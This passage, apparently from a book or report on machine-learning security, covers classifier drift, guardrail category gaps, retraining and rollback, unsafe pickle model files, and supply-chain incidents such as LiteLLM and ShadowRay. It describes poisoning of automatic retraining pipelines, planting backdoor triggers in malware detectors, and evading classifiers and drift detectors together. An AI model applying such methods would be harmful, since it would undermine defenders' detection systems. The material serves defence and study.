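Suppose a system recognises pedestrians by height alone. Its training examples are between 1 and 2 metres tall, and S extends to 10 metres. If the system classifies everything taller than 1 metre as a pedestrian, it accepts a range of 9 metres, 8 of which contain no examples, so R is 8/9, or 0.89. If it accepts only heights from 0.9 to 2.1 metres, R falls to 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. It then correctly rejects a lorry 4 metres high, but wrongly rejects a man with a child on his shoulders.

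Scheirer and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of R and the error on known examples. They include the error because a classifier that rejects everything would have no risk of the kind R measures. The weight sets the balance between the two terms, much as the threshold does in the invoice service, and someone still has to choose it.

Nobody can calculate these integrals for photographs with millions of pixel values, so engineers use out-of-distribution detection instead, which estimates how much an input differs from the training data and rejects it beyond some limit. One method uses the denominator of the softmax formula. For the wardrobe, the denominator is 9.41. If every score is 10 lower, it drops to 0.0004, which signals that the input is unfamiliar even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. But for the object with doubled features it rises to 57, which would make the stranger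 object seem more familiar. Methods that measure the distance to known examples avoid this mistake, but they need a good measure of distance.

None of this would necessarily stop the billboard attack, because a clear picture of a stop sign closely resembles the training data. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether looking for outliers would generalise better than training a model on examples of invalid inputs.

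Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tried to combine the two approaches in a guardrail for text and images. They started with 28 subcategories of harm in 11 groups and about 87,000 examples. During training, they randomly removed some categories from the list they gave the guardrail. They rewarded it for flagging harmful examples that fitted none of the remaining categories, and for proposing a name close to the missing category's. They report that this improved the detection of unlisted risks by 52.6 per cent.

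The method separates "harmful" from "on the list", so an unlisted harm no longer counts as safe by default. But the researchers could only remove categories they already had. The test therefore measures how the guardrail handles harms that its designers know about but its list omits, which is easier than recognising a harm that nobody has yet described.

### People who know how a system is abused

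A longer list of categories helps up to a point. Many developers now use language models to write training examples for each category, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that the detail of the list then limits what the guardrail can learn. A model told only to "write requests about fraud" produces a few typical cases, while subcategories make it cover more kinds. The paper also warns that very fine categories can have inconsistent boundaries. To limit false alarms, HaloGuard's developers also include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones and everyday requests from 17 areas such as education and programming.

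A single model may also struggle to cover many categories of threat. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had people label 32,460 examples in 15 unsafe categories and found that different kinds of threat interfere with one another when one guardrail has to learn them all. They got better results by sending inputs to specialised guardrails, which also lets a team add a category without retraining the other guardrails. However, this system is more complicated, and a threat sent to the wrong guardrail may go undetected.

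All these methods depend on somebody noticing that a category is missing, and the people who draw up the list are often not the ones who would notice. Uber's vehicle operators had encountered pedestrians away from crossings. A fraud investigator would know which false documents criminals send to an accounts department, and a malware analyst would ask about encrypted archives. A team could show such people the list before labelling begins and ask what is missing, then check what the code does with an input that fits none of the categories. This check would also reveal the assumption that "other" means "stationary", which more training data would not have corrected.

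Such a review takes a few days, far less than relabelling a dataset later. None of these studies measured how many gaps it finds, so the argument for it relies on examples like Tempe, where the company already had the missing knowledge.

Outsiders can help too if they can see the list. Rando and colleagues recommend that developers document what a filter covers and publish its known failures, and Evtimov and colleagues want a shared database of model failures. Publication also helps attackers find the gaps, but hiding the 17 concepts did not keep them secret for long, and anyone could discover the gap for violence by typing a request. The team will have to repeat the review periodically, because even a complete list becomes outdated when people invent new forms of abuse.

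## Models left without updates after deployment

A trained model becomes outdated in the same way as a list of categories. The attachment classifier can pass a properly run test in January and, without any change to the model, be easy to evade two years later. Employees start to receive kinds of file that were rare in the training data, and criminals drop the tricks that the model detects. Known failures also remain, so an attacker who finds an altered file that gets through can keep using it.

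### Two kinds of drift

Engineers call such a change drift. Let x be what the model sees of a file, such as its type and size, and let y be the correct answer. The files that arrive at time t follow a distribution with two factors:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x)

Pₜ(x) describes how often each kind of input arrives, and Pₜ(y | x) gives the probability of each correct answer for that kind of input. With 0 as the time of training, drift in the inputs alone means

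Pₜ(x) ≠ P₀(x), while Pₜ(y | x) = P₀(y | x)

and drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs means

Pₜ(y | x) ≠ P₀(y | x)

Suppose the classifier errs on 1 per cent of documents and 10 per cent of archives. If the inputs drift so that archives grow from 5 to 30 per cent of the mail, its overall error rate rises from 1.45 to 3.7 per cent, even though archives are no more dangerous than before. Now suppose the classifier treats all shortcut files as harmless, and 2 per cent of them are malicious at release. If criminals start using shortcut files and the malicious share rises to 60 per cent, the relation between file type and maliciousness has drifted.

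A team can detect the growth in archives by comparing the shares of file types, as it would when validating training data. That comparison won't reveal the change in shortcut files if their number stays constant. To detect that change, the team has to find out which files were actually malicious. Malware researchers often use "concept drift" for both kinds of change, so a paper that reports concept drift may have measured only the inputs.

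Adversarial training does little to protect an outdated malware detector, because a new malware family can differ from every old example by far more than ε, the largest perturbation covered in training. It may even make the problem worse, because its cost gives a company a reason to retrain less often.

### How random test splits hid the decay

For years, published results gave little sign of this problem, and some Android malware detectors reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) traced much of this success to how researchers split their data. The usual method, cross-validation, shuffles all the apps and divides them into, for example, ten parts. Researchers train the detector on nine parts and test it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. They may therefore train a detector on apps from 2016 and test it on apps from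 2014. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so the training data will usually include a relative of each malicious test app, whereas a deployed detector will meet new families with no relatives in its training data.

The group collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious, and tested two well-known malware detectors. On shuffled data, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

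The share of malware in the test data also affects a detector's score. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86 per cent malware. When Pendlebury's group kept the correct time order but used 90 per cent malware in both training and testing, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. A program that labelled every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test.

Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, since a detector could otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware. They put this share at about 10 per cent for Android, based on estimates between 6 and 18.8 per cent.

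They also defined a measure of performance over time, Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ from k = 1 to N − 1 of [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)]/2

Here f is any measure of performance, such as the F1 score, N is the number of test periods, and f(xₖ) is the result in period k. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, so a team deciding when to retrain still needs the monthly figures.

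The group then used AUT to compare the benefit of retraining with the main work it requires, labelling new apps. Each month they chose the apps whose classification was least certain, added the correct labels and retrained the detector. The last column of the table is calculated for a company that can label 80 apps a day, an estimate the group took from earlier research.

| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT | Days of labelling |
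|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 709 (1 per cent) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 7,189 (10 per cent) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 90 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 900 |

For Drebin, nine days of labelling produced more than half the gain of 900 days, so labelling effort is a poor reason never to retrain. But even with every label, neither detector regained its score on shuffled data. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

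### Old detectors and new apps

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period in *LAMDA*, training detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and testing them on apps up to 2025. The detector that did best on apps from the training years missed 1.7 per cent of malware from those years, 50.5 per cent from 2016–17 and 64.1 per cent from 2018–25. Over the same periods, its false-alarm rate fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent. A company that judged the detector by users' complaints about false alarms would therefore have thought it was improving.

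*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retraining prevents the decline. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for detectors that use each app's permissions and code and start with 2013 data. Two of the detectors received 400 newly labelled apps a month, about five days' work at the rate above. One used a 2023 method by Chen, Ding and Wagner, and the other used CADE, a program that looks for unfamiliar files.

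| Test apps | Never retrained | Retrained monthly, Chen's method | Retrained monthly, CADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 95.9 | 92.4 |
| 2016–17 | 40.3 | 87.0 | 52.2 |
| 2018–25 | 35.7 | 70.5 | 20.6 |

Chen's method helped greatly, but its score still fell by a quarter. CADE ended with a lower score than the unretrained detector. The underlying models differ, however, so retraining may not be the cause.

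The features that drifted most were those based on which functions call one another. They drifted more in harmless apps than in malicious ones, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. A detector can therefore become outdated even if no attacker is trying to evade it.

The two studies share several researchers and use the same archive of apps, so they do not confirm each other independently. Their results also varied widely between years. Neither dataset has a realistic share of malware, which distorts F1 scores more than Haque's miss rates, because miss rates don't depend on the number of harmless apps. Few companies would leave a malware detector without updates for a decade, and none of these studies measured how long companies wait to update.

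Some researchers hope to avoid retraining. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs each app and judges its behaviour, without training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector trained on apps up to 2016 fell from 92 to 62 per cent. However, the new system still missed about 23 per cent of malware from 2021, partly because some apps do nothing malicious while being observed. Its underlying models may also have learned about these malware families from text written after 2021, which would break the rule that training data must predate test data.

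### Why a better model can't go straight into service

A company may be unable to switch to a better model even when one is ready. Evtimov and colleagues found that code that processed a model's outputs often relied on them following a particular distribution. A fixed threshold, like the 0.8 in the attachment classifier, is a simple example, while stored outputs are harder to deal with.

Suppose the attachment company keeps each sender's average score for the past 90 days and investigates anyone whose score suddenly jumps. If a new model gives generally higher scores, the scores of thousands of honest senders will jump on the day it goes live. The team can't adjust the code yet because it has too few scores from the new model. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, teams ran the old and new models in parallel until the new one had produced enough data. This slowed the release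 of security fixes, and exploitable weaknesses in models often persisted for long periods.

A company that has kept the original attachments could run the new model on them and replace 90 days of scores at once. This takes storage and computing time, and privacy rules may have required the company to delete the files.

Retraining a model only on new data can also make it lose what it learned from older data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in malware detectors. An attacker could then reuse malware from five years ago. The usual remedy is to mix stored older examples into each update.

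An updated model can have a higher average score and still miss attacks that the old model caught. Suppose the old model misclassifies 1,000 files in a test set of 100,000 and the new one misclassifies only 600. If the old model classified 150 of those 600 correctly, the update has introduced 150 new errors, and one of those files may be a known attack. A team can guard against this by keeping every attack it has caught and releasing a new model only if it detects all of them.

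### A guard that the team can change in a day

To avoid these delays, Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model unchanged and placing separate defences in front of it. If attackers discover that certain padding gets malicious PDFs past the classifier, the team can block PDFs containing it the same day. The classifier's scores for all other files stay the same, so the stored averages remain valid.

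This kind of guard stops only attacks that somebody has noticed, and criminals can change the padding to get around it. It also cannot make up for a general decline in the detector's accuracy. If a detector misses 64 per cent of malware, the team would need so many rules that it would in effect be writing a second detector by hand.

The team could instead use a learned safeguard, such as a drift detector, which picks out unfamiliar files for a person to inspect. Attackers can target this model too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attackers who had to evade both models at once. In one dataset, 6,212 files arrived in a month and analysts could usually inspect the 500 most unfamiliar, about 8 per cent. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malicious file harmless and the drift detector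 left it out of those 500.

CADE, one of the two drift detectors Yang and colleagues tested, converts each file into a point and measures its distance from the centre of each class. An attacker can therefore try to move a malicious file towards the centre of the harmless class, instead of just across the classifier's boundary. They report that some attacks that worked against the classifier worked poorly against the drift detectors. This suggests that a detector built differently from the classifier adds protection, at least until attackers design attacks to evade both.

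### Retraining, filtering, rollback and withdrawal

Patching ordinary software means replacing faulty code. A team with a faulty model has four options, none of which matches that exactly.

Only retraining can correct what the model has learned, but it is slow and may introduce new errors. Filtering with a guard is fast but leaves the weakness open to anyone who gets around the filter.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model. It can undo a bad update, such as one trained on poisoned data, if the team kept the earlier model along with its thresholds and stored outputs. It also brings back every weakness that the update had fixed, and it does not help with drift, because the earlier model is even more out of date.

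Withdrawal means switching the model off, as Microsoft did with Tay. A company can do this quickly only if something else, such as a person or a simpler program, can take over. Withdrawal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Google could change the model inside Gmail, but it could not recall the public version of Magika from users' computers.

### Who hears about a flaw in a model

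The CVE entry for a flaw in ordinary software typically lists the affected versions, so a company can check whether it uses one. The flaws in vLLM received CVE numbers because they were in code. Flaws in a model's behaviour fit this scheme badly. Every classifier makes mistakes, so it is unclear when a mistake becomes a vulnerability. A reasonable test would be whether an attacker can cause the error at will. Even when a flaw meets that test, there may be no corrected version to list, and other companies may have built models on the faulty one under different names.

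Evtimov and colleagues want a shared database of model failures, modeled on the CVE list but with examples in a standard format. A team that builds object detectors could download videos in which other detectors had missed a pedestrian and train on them directly. These examples would help a defender more than a CVE number alone, but they wouldn't show which products fail on the same video.

Without a shared register, a person who finds a flaw depends on the vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36 per cent of the companies. Another 40 per cent paid for valid reports, and most of the rest accepted reports without payment. Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often their policies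 accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a language model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
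| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accepted flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as one against reading another customer's data. When they excluded a flaw, they most often argued that it had no demonstrable impact or was expected behaviour. Five pointed out that the results could not be reproduced reliably. In its policy, OpenAI described problems with a model as unsuitable for its reward programme because they are not separate flaws that "can be fixed directly". This describes the engineering fairly, but users remain exposed to a weakness that the vendor knows about. OpenAI and seven other vendors offered another channel for such reports, without a reward.

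Adversarial examples came up only five times, although they dominate academic research. A customer who finds a reliable way past a malware classifier may therefore not know whether the vendor wants to hear about it. When a company builds on someone else's model, the person reporting a flaw may also not know which company can fix it.

The study covers written policies up to August 2025, but not how companies handle actual reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still apply to it. For example, the company behind Cursor, a programming assistant, has no AI rules in its policy but has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

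### Automatic retraining on files that attackers send

Automatic retraining on live data lets anyone who can send files influence the next model. It is still attractive because it seems to solve drift, and it appeals to security companies because they face so much new malware, by one estimate 560,000 files a day.

Suppose, to simplify, that the attachment classifier blocks any file with more than 40 suspicious commands. An attacker sends thousands of malicious files with 39. Because nobody reports them, the company stores them as harmless, and retraining raises the limit to 42. The attacker then sends files with 41. After ten such rounds the limit is 60, although each update looks like a normal response to changing mail.

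Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested how retraining on altered malware affects a malware detector. They added entries to each malicious Windows program's declared list of outside functions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, and put the altered files into the training data labelled "harmless". When these files made up 2.85 per cent of the data, the retrained detector missed 14 per cent of malware, compared with 5 per cent before. More heavily altered files did less damage, even at 6.7 per cent of the data.

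Most of this damage came from a rise in the detector's threshold from 0.60 to 0.79. False alarms fell from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent, and the detector ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. A team that noticed the change could probably recover much of the lost detection by lowering the threshold. The attack also depended on the false labels, since the detector's performance remained stable with correct ones. The experiment used a subset of only 12,500 files, and Dolejš and colleagues call it preliminary.

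They also tested a filter made of three models, each examining a different aspect of a file. The detector could train on a file only if all three models gave the same result for it. The filter stopped 95.6 per cent of the heavily altered files but also discarded 15.5 per cent of the clean ones. Some of the discarded files may be the unfamiliar ones a team needs to keep up with drift.

Correct labels do not fully remove the danger. Yang and colleagues consider a company that retrains its model on the most unfamiliar files it receives, including some from public platforms where anyone can upload. An attacker can plant a backdoor by uploading harmless programs that contain the trigger and look unusual enough for the company to select. An analyst correctly labels them harmless, and the retrained model may then classify malware with the same trigger as harmless too. But the attacker can change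 only some features without breaking the program, just 17 of 2,381 in one of the two datasets.

Updating a model in small steps, instead of retraining it from scratch, can make poisoning last longer. Examples stored to prevent forgetting are reused in every later update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one false label among them therefore does damage each time. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) adds that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. That assumption fails if a model learns from one new batch at a time and an attacker controls most of a batch.

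A company can still automate most of the work if it keeps a test set that never includes live data. Before each release, a program can use that set to compare the new model with both the current one and the one from a year earlier, because small changes that each pass a monthly comparison may add up to a large one. A person should approve any release in which the threshold or the miss rate has moved by more than a set amount. The team also has to replace part of the test set from time to time with files that an analyst has examined, or the set will become outdated.

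## Unpatched libraries and unsafe model files

Automatically installing the newest libraries lets outsiders change a company's code, which usually gives an attacker more power than influencing its model through automatic retraining. A malicious program on the attachment company's mail server can read the mail, copy passwords and replace the classifier, and its author does not need to know how the classifier works.

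The attachment classifier might consist of a few hundred lines of the company's own code, dozens of outside libraries and a pre-trained model. Any of these dependencies can contain an old flaw the company has not patched, like the outdated copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's testers found. An attacker can also slip malicious code into a new release. Updating quickly protects against old flaws but increases the risk of installing a malicious release before anyone has noticed it.

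### Model files that run programs

Python programmers have traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the stored object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of instruction that matter most to an attacker, one that imports a function by name and one that calls that function with values stored in the file.

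A pickle file can contain instructions to import a function and call it. A harmless model file uses them to create the model's tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with any command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has classified anything. Opening an untrusted pickle file is therefore like running an untrusted program, and programmers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

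Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for sharing models, released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a short text header followed by raw numbers. It has no instruction that calls a function, so loading it cannot run code. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format also limits the header to 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. These protections cover only loading, so the weights may still contain a backdoor, and a script supplied with the model may be malicious.

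Users who need pickle files can load them with a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has one, which has been on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular model repositories that offered models only as pickle, and 15.4 per cent of them contained a model that PyTorch's loader would refuse. Some library maintainers respond by switching the loader off. The text-processing library flair does this to load its own models, which leaves its users unprotected. Kellas's group built a loader that derives a separate approved list for each library from that library's source code. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80 per cent of 252 harmless ones.

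Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. Most look for the names of dangerous functions, but some harmless models use those functions too. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25 per cent. Scanners also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on pickle files packed in ways that machine-learning libraries can open, and none of the three could scan any of the files. The photographs that PIL and OpenCV decoded differently got past a check in much the same way.

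DITTO, the scanner Qin's group built, follows a file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones and checks how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in the group's test and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. On the 9,544 pickle models the group found on Hugging Face, that rate would produce about 67 false alarms, compared with about 2,400 for PickleScan. The group designed some of the malicious test files itself, so the perfect detection rate may not hold against attacks the group did not think of.

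Cryptographic signing lets users verify who published a file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since. The signature does not show what the file does, so an attacker who takes over the publisher's build system can use that system to sign malware.

| Protection | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
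|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Loading the file runs no code from it | Backdoors in the weights, malicious scripts supplied with the model |
| Restricted loader | The file can call only approved functions | Misuse of approved functions, users who switch it off |
| Scanner | Nothing certain; it finds patterns that its authors know | New or hidden attacks, time lost on false alarms |
| Signature | The key's holder signed exactly this file | A dishonest publisher, a stolen key or a hijacked build system |

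The safety of newer formats also depends on the library that reads them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in two other libraries, Keras and Skops, that let a model file open a command shell when a user loads the file. A company that avoids pickle therefore still needs to install updates to the libraries it uses.

### How common unsafe files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3 per cent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of every age and the second only new ones, so the difference doesn't measure a fall over time. It does suggest that people who publish new models now mostly choose safer formats, while many older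 pickle files remain in use. Well-known companies still publish new pickle files, and the most popular in Qin's sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Malicious files are much rarer and harder to count. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by April 2025, after a scan of 1.41 million repositories. If each model had its own repository, about 3.7 per cent of repositories were affected. But a suspicious issue is not proof of malware, and Protect AI sells scanning. In Qin's sample of 8,859 files, Hugging Face's scanners had labelled 21 "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". Qin's group counted all 21 as harmless.

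Researchers have also confirmed real attacks by hand. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 malicious models on Hugging Face, some of which opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the victim's machine. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four malware samples, one of which Hugging Face removed within two days of the report. Criminals or pranksters do upload such files, but these counts can't be used to estimate how common the files are across the whole hub, because each count depends on which files the researchers collected and what their tools could recognise.

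### Names as the only check

Many programs request a dependency by name and install whatever package currently has that name. In December 2022, this exposed people who used PyTorch's nightly build, an unfinished version released every day. The build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and the standard installer, pip, gave the PyPI package priority. Security engineers call this attack dependency confusion.

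According to PyTorch, Linux users who installed the nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the false package. It contained a program that collected login keys, environment variables (settings in which programmers often store passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The program sent them out through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It ran only if the user's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch did not say how many victims there were. The security company Wiz (2022) notes that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but victims had no way to check this.

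PyTorch could easily have registered the dependency's name on PyPI before anyone else did. Afterwards, it renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder under the new name.

Model hubs have a similar problem with abandoned names. A model's address usually combines an account name with a model name, such as "acme/invoice-reader". If Acme deletes its account, someone else may be able to register "acme" and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still requests that address will download the stranger's file, and if it is a malicious pickle file, loading it will run the stranger's code.

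Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, named this attack Model Namespace Reuse in 2025 and disclosed it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the group demonstrated the attack on Google and Microsoft products. The demonstration did not measure harm to customers. Users can remain exposed for years, from when the owner gives up the name until the hub blocks it or every user changes their code. Carlini and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they bought expired domains that image datasets still listed.

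### Malicious code in genuine packages

Checking a package's name does not protect users if an attacker can publish under that name. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker released four malicious versions of Ultralytics' popular Python library for image recognition. A summary quoted in Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* attributes the attack to a flaw in the project's automated build process that had already been reported. The attacker used the flaw to tamper with the build cache, which stores files for reuse to save time.

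PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how provenance records helped the investigators. The records for the first two malicious versions showed that the project's real build process had published them, so investigators knew to search the source code and the build. The attacker published the other two with an old access token that nobody had revoked, and they had no such records. Their absence was visible, but installers did not yet check for it.

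Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions of the package were available for more than 12 hours. These versions installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Schulz and colleagues thought the number of victims could be substantial but had no count.

The best-documented case of 2026 involved LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services and that users install 15 to 20 million times a week. Its developers scanned its code with Trivy, a security tool that attackers had compromised. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attackers obtained publishing credentials through Trivy. On 24 March 2026, the attackers used such credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI.

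Both versions searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. The first had to be imported before it could do this, but the second only had to be installed (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute, in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the LiteLLM package. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of them fetch the newest version automatically.

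LiteLLM's developers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. The 119,000 downloads would then have averaged almost 3,000 a minute, well above the library's normal rate, so PyPI's longer figure is more plausible. The download count does not measure the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

LiteLLM's developers had fixed the version of every dependency in its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies, so customers who used the image did not receive the malicious releases. The incident shows the value of fixing versions, because users of the same software had different outcomes on the same day.

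One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) about a breach that may have exposed company and user data. In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Mercor describes itself as one of thousands of affected firms, an unverified figure that makes its own failure look less unusual. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. The breach came through a library Mercor did not write, and it put customers' training methods at risk as well as Mercor's own data.

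### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source framework that runs programs submitted by users, spreading machine-learning jobs over a cluster of computers. If a company leaves a Ray server open to the internet, strangers can submit programs to it. Attackers have broken into Ray this way, without needing a malicious package.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maker disputed that it was a flaw. Its position is understandable, since running submitted programs is harmless in a closed network where every user is trusted. But because of the dispute, a team that installed every update and read every scan report could still have had an open cluster. VentureBeat explained in its report on the first attacks that the flaw had no patch and did not appear in security scans.

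Oligo Security disclosed the attacks, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. VentureBeat reported that attackers had by then been exploiting the flaw for seven months and had gained access to computing power, passwords and other sensitive data at thousands of companies.

In November 2025, some 20 months later, Oligo described a second campaign. The attackers used Ray's own functions to spread from one exposed cluster to the next and mine cryptocurrency. They distributed their malware through the code-sharing site GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November, they had moved to its competitor GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. These counts may include servers that were never hijacked,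 and they do not measure the cost of the stolen computing time. The increase shows that publicity in 2024 did not persuade enough companies to close their servers.

### Four practices and what they would have changed

A component inventory lists every library, model and dataset that a system uses, with its version, its source, its hash, the machines that run it and the person responsible. It has to include indirect dependencies. LiteLLM's developers warned that some people had installed the malicious versions indirectly, because another program they used depended on LiteLLM. The developers published scripts that search old build logs to help companies that did not know where they used the library.

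Pinning means fixing each dependency at a chosen version. A version number alone is weak protection because an attacker can give a fake package the same number. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file that also records hashes, and notes that the common command pip freeze does not record them. A team can pin a model to a particular revision and its hash, or keep its own copy.

The table is written for a company that used each piece of software, but two of the owners would have had to work for the project that published the software. The effects are inferred from how each attack worked.

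| Incident | Inventory | Pinned version and hash | Isolated machine | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly | Shows which passwords to replace | Blocks the false package | Blocks the theft if DNS is restricted too | At PyTorch, reserves the name |
| Ultralytics | Locates the machines that may be mining | Blocks all four versions | Prevents the download of the miner | At Ultralytics, fixes the reported flaw and revokes the token |
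| Ray | Reveals forgotten servers | Has no effect | Prevents attacks from the internet | Closes the server despite the dispute |
| Abandoned model names | Shows which programs request the model | Blocks the replacement file | Limits what malicious code can reach | Notices that the original account has gone |
| LiteLLM | Finds indirect installations | Blocks both versions | Blocks uploads to unknown addresses | Replaces stolen credentials the same day |

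Isolating a machine means restricting its outgoing connections as well as its incoming ones. The torchtriton program sent data out through DNS, which many networks leave open. A machine that runs LiteLLM needs some internet access to reach AI services, so the company would have to list the addresses the machine may contact. Training machines are easier to isolate because a team can copy the data and libraries onto them beforehand. Researchers may dislike this because they can no longer install a new library in the middle of an experiment.

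A more serious drawback of pinning is that a pinned library receives no fixes. A team that pinned vLLM before its developers fixed its image-handling flaws would still have a vulnerable server. PyPI therefore suggests a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. This would have blocked the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which were available for less time than that. If the false PyTorch package appeared on 25 December, the cooldown would have protected users of the nightly builds only until the 28th.

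A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the malware first. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, but if everyone had waited three days, detection would have depended on researchers who scan new packages. Urgent security fixes should skip the wait, and the popular update tools Dependabot and Renovate exempt them by default.

Dependencies need a named owner mainly because somebody has to decide which updates are urgent. A system with 200 dependencies, each with one release a month, gets about ten updates every working day. Most can wait for the team to test them in a weekly batch. Without an owner, a team will probably either accept every update automatically, as many LiteLLM users did, or leave its pinned versions unchanged for years.

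### Ordinary faults in machine-learning software

Much of this evidence concerns ordinary software faults that have little connection to machine learning. The campaign that reached LiteLLM also put malicious code into telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services, and PyPI gave users of both packages the same advice. Dependency confusion, stolen tokens and open servers can harm any company. A company that already controls its ordinary dependencies should extend those controls to its machine-learning team before it buys specialised tools.

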